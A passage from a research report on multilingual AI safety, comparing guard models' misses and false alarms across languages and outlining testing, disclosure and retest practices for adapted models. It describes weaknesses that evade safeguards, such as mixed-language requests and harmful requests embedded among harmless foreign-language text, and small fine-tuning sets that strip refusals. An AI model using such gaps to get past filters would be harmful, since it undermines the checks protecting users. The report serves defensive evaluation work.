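The experiments on RefusEU, MSD and sparse weight editing all used requests in one language at a time, so it is unknown whether these repairs help with code-switched or romanised text. RefusEU comes closest to everyday writing because some of its requests imitate slang, dialect or misspelling, but a filter removed any that were not in the expected language. MSD might be the easiest to adapt to such text, since it needs only the altered request and a good English version, but its teacher would still have to understand the request.

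These teams also tested their models straight after the repair. They don't report whether the new refusals survive further fine-tuning, even on harmless examples.

One way round this is to make the repair last. Shin and Hwang's layer swap works on a model that has already learned its new language. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* used another late repair, which adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model:

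repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (weights of a safe model − weights of a deliberately unsafe copy)

Liang and colleagues object that this requires someone to create an unsafe model, and that adding the difference to all the weights gives little control over the effects on other abilities. Their own edit takes a single calculation, so a developer could recompute it after each round of fine-tuning. They showed that it works on top of MPO, but they did not show that it can restore refusals weakened by ordinary fine-tuning.

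## Filters, testing and disclosure across languages

No fix tested so far makes a model refuse every harmful request in every language. Many companies therefore run a guard model alongside the main model and block any message or answer the guard labels unsafe. A company can replace the guard without changing the main model's weights.

### Why a guard can miss what the model misses

A guard is only useful if it catches requests that the main model fails to refuse. Suppose that, in some language, the main model answers 20% of harmful requests and the guard misses 30% of harmful requests. If the two fail independently, harmful content gets through for 20% × 30% = 6% of these requests. If the guard misses every request that the model answers, the figure stays at 20%.

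Some overlap is likely, because most guards are themselves small language models, fine-tuned mainly on English. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compared its guard with five earlier ones. Three were trained only on English data and a fourth on about 94% English data, while the training data for the fifth, Meta's Llama Guard 3, is unknown. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety filters for Polish, Llama Guard supports eight languages. Mismatched generalisation can therefore affect a guard too. It may understand a request in Swahili without having learned to label it as harmful.

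### What the guards' developers report

Developers usually rate guards by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on 1.91 million exchanges in 17 languages. About three quarters of these were machine translations from English that kept the labels of the originals. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the PolyGuard model built on Qwen2.5 7B and for five of the eight other guards they tested.

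| Guard | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual | XSafety, English | XSafety, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 61.2 | 26.0 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 69.0 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 |
| Google's moderation tool | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 |

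MD-Judge and DuoGuard do well on MultiJail in English but lose more than half their score in other languages. PolyGuard loses only 7.5 points, although its training covered just five of MultiJail's nine other languages. Its score halves on XSafety, and missing languages can't explain that drop because its training covered eight of the nine non-English languages there. Every guard in the table does worse on the multilingual XSafety, so the texts or their automatic labels may be partly responsible.

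MrGuard writes a short explanation before giving its label. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The training moved from plain translations to versions full of local slang and references. They treated every MultiJail request as harmful, so precision is always 1, and the approximate recall in the table is calculated as F1 ÷ (2 − F1).

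| Guard | Languages in MrGuard's training | Swahili, Italian and Korean |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 95% | 93% |
| GuardReasoner | 85% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 60% | 34% |
| DuoGuard | 58% | 18% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 36% | 11% |

MrGuard's scores are impressive, but they give little idea of how often it would block an honest user. Three of the five test sets that Yang and colleagues used contain only requests they counted as harmful, so a guard that flagged every message would score 100% on them. The other two include harmless text, but the bar for harm was low. In one, any text with an average toxicity above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 counted as unsafe.

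MrGuard also performed well on mixed-language text. When the researchers mixed English with one other language, its recall on MultiJail fell from about 97% to 94%, while WildGuard's fell from 91% to 69%. A harder test placed each harmful request among harmless questions in another language. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from about 63% to 5%, and MrGuard's from 93% to 86%. Deng and colleagues class the language of the harmless questions as high-resource, so the harmless text around the request probably lowered recall more than any shortage of training data did.

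Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3 scored about 26 on the multilingual benchmark XSafety when Kumar and colleagues tested it, and about 61 when Yang and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues used only some of the benchmark's topics and labelled the requests differently.

### Misses and false alarms

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report misses and false alarms separately. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines, then write texts that break or follow each rule. The test covers 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately, and includes simple requests, requests disguised as professional enquiries, and answers. Each cell gives the share of unsafe texts missed, then the share of safe texts wrongly flagged.

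| Guard | Simple requests | Disguised requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B | 1% / 6% | 3% / 19% | 51% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6% / 27% | 28% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
| PolyGuard | 33% / 22% | 79% / 2% | 76% / 17% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56% / 6% | 96% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% / 3% | 97% / 1% | 95% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 54% / 46% | 53% / 45% | 55% / 45% |

The comparison favours BabelGuard, the researchers' own model. They trained it on the same rules, and gave the relevant rule only to BabelGuard 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other guards relied on their own definitions of harm. Many of the rules concern matters such as human oversight or the labelling of AI-generated content, which ordinary guards aren't built to enforce, so their misses here don't necessarily mean that they overlook dangerous requests.

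A fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard uses a version of BabelGuard trained without a tenth of the rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave it those rules at test time, it missed 23% of the simple requests, 28% of the disguised ones and 58% of the answers. These miss rates are no better than gpt-oss-safeguard's on the full test, although BabelGuard raised fewer false alarms on simple requests and the finished model was about nine times as fast.

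BabelGuard's F1 score, which can run from 0 to 1, varied little by language. For simple requests, it ranged from 0.95 in German, Korean and Spanish to 0.99 in French. For disguised requests, it ranged from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese, and for answers, from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish. English never scored highest. But all 13 settings use widely supported languages, so the results don't show how well the guard would work in Swahili or Javanese. The rules also differ, with 157 in Chinese and 10 in Turkish, so a difference in score may have nothing to do with language.

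The results for answers matter most, because checking the answer is the last chance to stop harm when the main model fails to refuse. Even the best guard missed half of the unsafe answers. Some of these misses may be answers whose labels are open to dispute, since individual human annotators agreed with only 72.6% of the labels for answers.

Even a low false-alarm rate can block many harmless messages, because most messages are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a guard that misses 3% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 19% of harmless ones, as BabelGuard does on disguised requests, would catch 97 harmful messages and block 1,881 harmless ones. Real users would trigger fewer false alarms, because the harmless requests in the test were written to look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 1B flags safe and unsafe texts about equally often, which is no better than guessing.

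### Testing the model and the product

A company can measure how often the main model refuses with the filters off, or test the whole product as people use it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both, because a test of the product alone can't show which part failed. The figures below are invented and show the number of harmful answers per 100 harmful requests.

| Language | Model alone | Product with filters |
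|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 |
| Language A | 30 | 28 |
| Language B | 30 | 3 |
| Language C | 5 | 5 |

In language A, both the model and the filters are weak. In language B, the model is weak but the filters block the harmful output it fails to refuse, which becomes a problem if the company releases the weights or a customer uses the model without the filters. In language C, the model refuses as well as it does in English, but the filters stop nothing. Product tests alone would make B look safer than C, although B would benefit from more refusal training and C from better filters.

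In its brief, published on 7 July 2026, the Forum accepts that no company can test all of the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth. It suggests three tiers. Companies would test a model's full capabilities in a few priority languages, chosen by factors such as the number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, and the variety of scripts and language families. They would test basic capabilities in a second group, and set a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages.

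Under this plan alone, the languages where refusals have often been weakest would get the least testing. The Forum therefore advises covering more languages in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can pick any language, however few customers speak it.

It also recommends that native speakers carry out the attacks, and that people who know both the language and the dangerous subject design and grade the tests. Companies should validate a model judge separately in each language before relying on it. This advice fits the large differences between languages in the joint testing exercise. Companies should also publish results by language, script, type of harm and method of attack, and report how much the graders disagreed.

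For dangerous technical subjects, the Forum wants tests to measure how much a model adds to what the user could already do. An answer in Korean might be harmless if the same facts are easy to find on Korean websites, but serious if they aren't. Testers therefore need a baseline for each language, such as what a person could find by searching the web in that language. They must also keep the test questions secret, since translators and translation services can leak them.

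The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, so it isn't a full plan for testing everyday harms such as bad advice on self-harm. It sets no pass mark and doesn't bind anyone, including the companies that fund the Forum.

### What developers disclose

In May 2025, Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found that 5 had reports describing multilingual safety training and red-teaming. There seems to be no newer count of this kind for text models, so it is unclear whether disclosure has improved.

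Published safety tests can leave out languages in which people use a model. Yong and colleagues point out that Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. Yong and colleagues ask companies to state plainly which languages have had no safety training, so that speakers of those languages can judge the risk.

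They also ask for both the average score and the worst score across languages. On XSafety, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT had a higher average safety score than PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1). A company choosing by the average would pick ChatGPT, even though it is less safe in its weakest language than PaLM-2 is in its own.

Comparing models by their worst scores is fair only if they are all tested in the same languages. Llama 2's lowest score was 63.5, slightly better than ChatGPT's, but Llama 2 had no results in Arabic or Bengali, and Bengali was ChatGPT's weakest language. In the eight languages with results for both models, ChatGPT's lowest score was 79.0. If companies choose which languages to report, they can raise a model's worst score by leaving out its weakest language.

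According to the Forum, AI companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026 recognised the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. The Forum cites the commitments as a sign of how much testing is still missing.

### After someone else adapts the model

A developer's test results for a model may no longer hold after another company fine-tunes it, and the developer may not know about the change. The company that fine-tuned the model is in the best position to retest it because it knows what it changed and who will use the model, but it may also have the least money and experience to do so.

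European law rarely imposes the duties of a model provider on a company that adapts a model to a new language. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, and the duties then cover only the modification. Language adaptation usually falls far below this threshold. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, trained OLMo 2 on 200 million tokens per language, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to pretrain it, yet its safety scores fell. Other legal duties may apply, for instance if the company builds the model into a high-risk product.

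The threshold is based on how much computing a change needs, which is a poor guide to how much safety the change removes. Poppi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to make two models comply with many harmful requests in several languages.

### A small retest

Suppose a company has adapted Gemma 3 4B for Portuguese speakers, the case in which Hawkins and colleagues found damage that an English test would have missed. The company could send the original and adapted models the same 300 harmful requests in four forms, along with 100 harmless requests that sound risky.

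| Form of the requests | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| English | A general weakening of refusals | Damage limited to Portuguese |
| Portuguese | Damage that affects the intended users | Damage in other languages |
| Spanish | Damage that spreads to a related language | Damage in unrelated languages |
| Portuguese mixed with English | Refusals that fail when users switch languages | Other mixtures and unusual spellings |

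The company needs to test both models, because the original may already have given harmful answers as often as the adapted one. If compliance rises in all four forms, the training has probably weakened refusals in general. If it rises only in Portuguese, the company could add Portuguese refusals to the training data and test again. If compliance falls but the answers to harmless requests become incoherent or turn into refusals, the model hasn't become safer in any useful sense.

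A test with too few requests can easily miss a real rise in harmful answers. If the true rate rose from 5% to 12%, a test with 300 requests would find a statistically significant difference almost nine times in ten, while a test with 100 would find one less than half the time.

The whole test needs 3,200 answers (400 requests × 4 forms × 2 models), which a model judge can grade cheaply. People fluent in the languages should check perhaps 100 answers in each form, half from each model, because the judge could count more answers as harmful just because their Portuguese is more fluent.

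The company can then run its guard over the same requests and answers to see what the finished product would block. This takes little extra work and shows both false alarms and misses. The company should also test some conversations with several messages, since Singhania and colleagues found differences between languages that appeared only after the first exchange.
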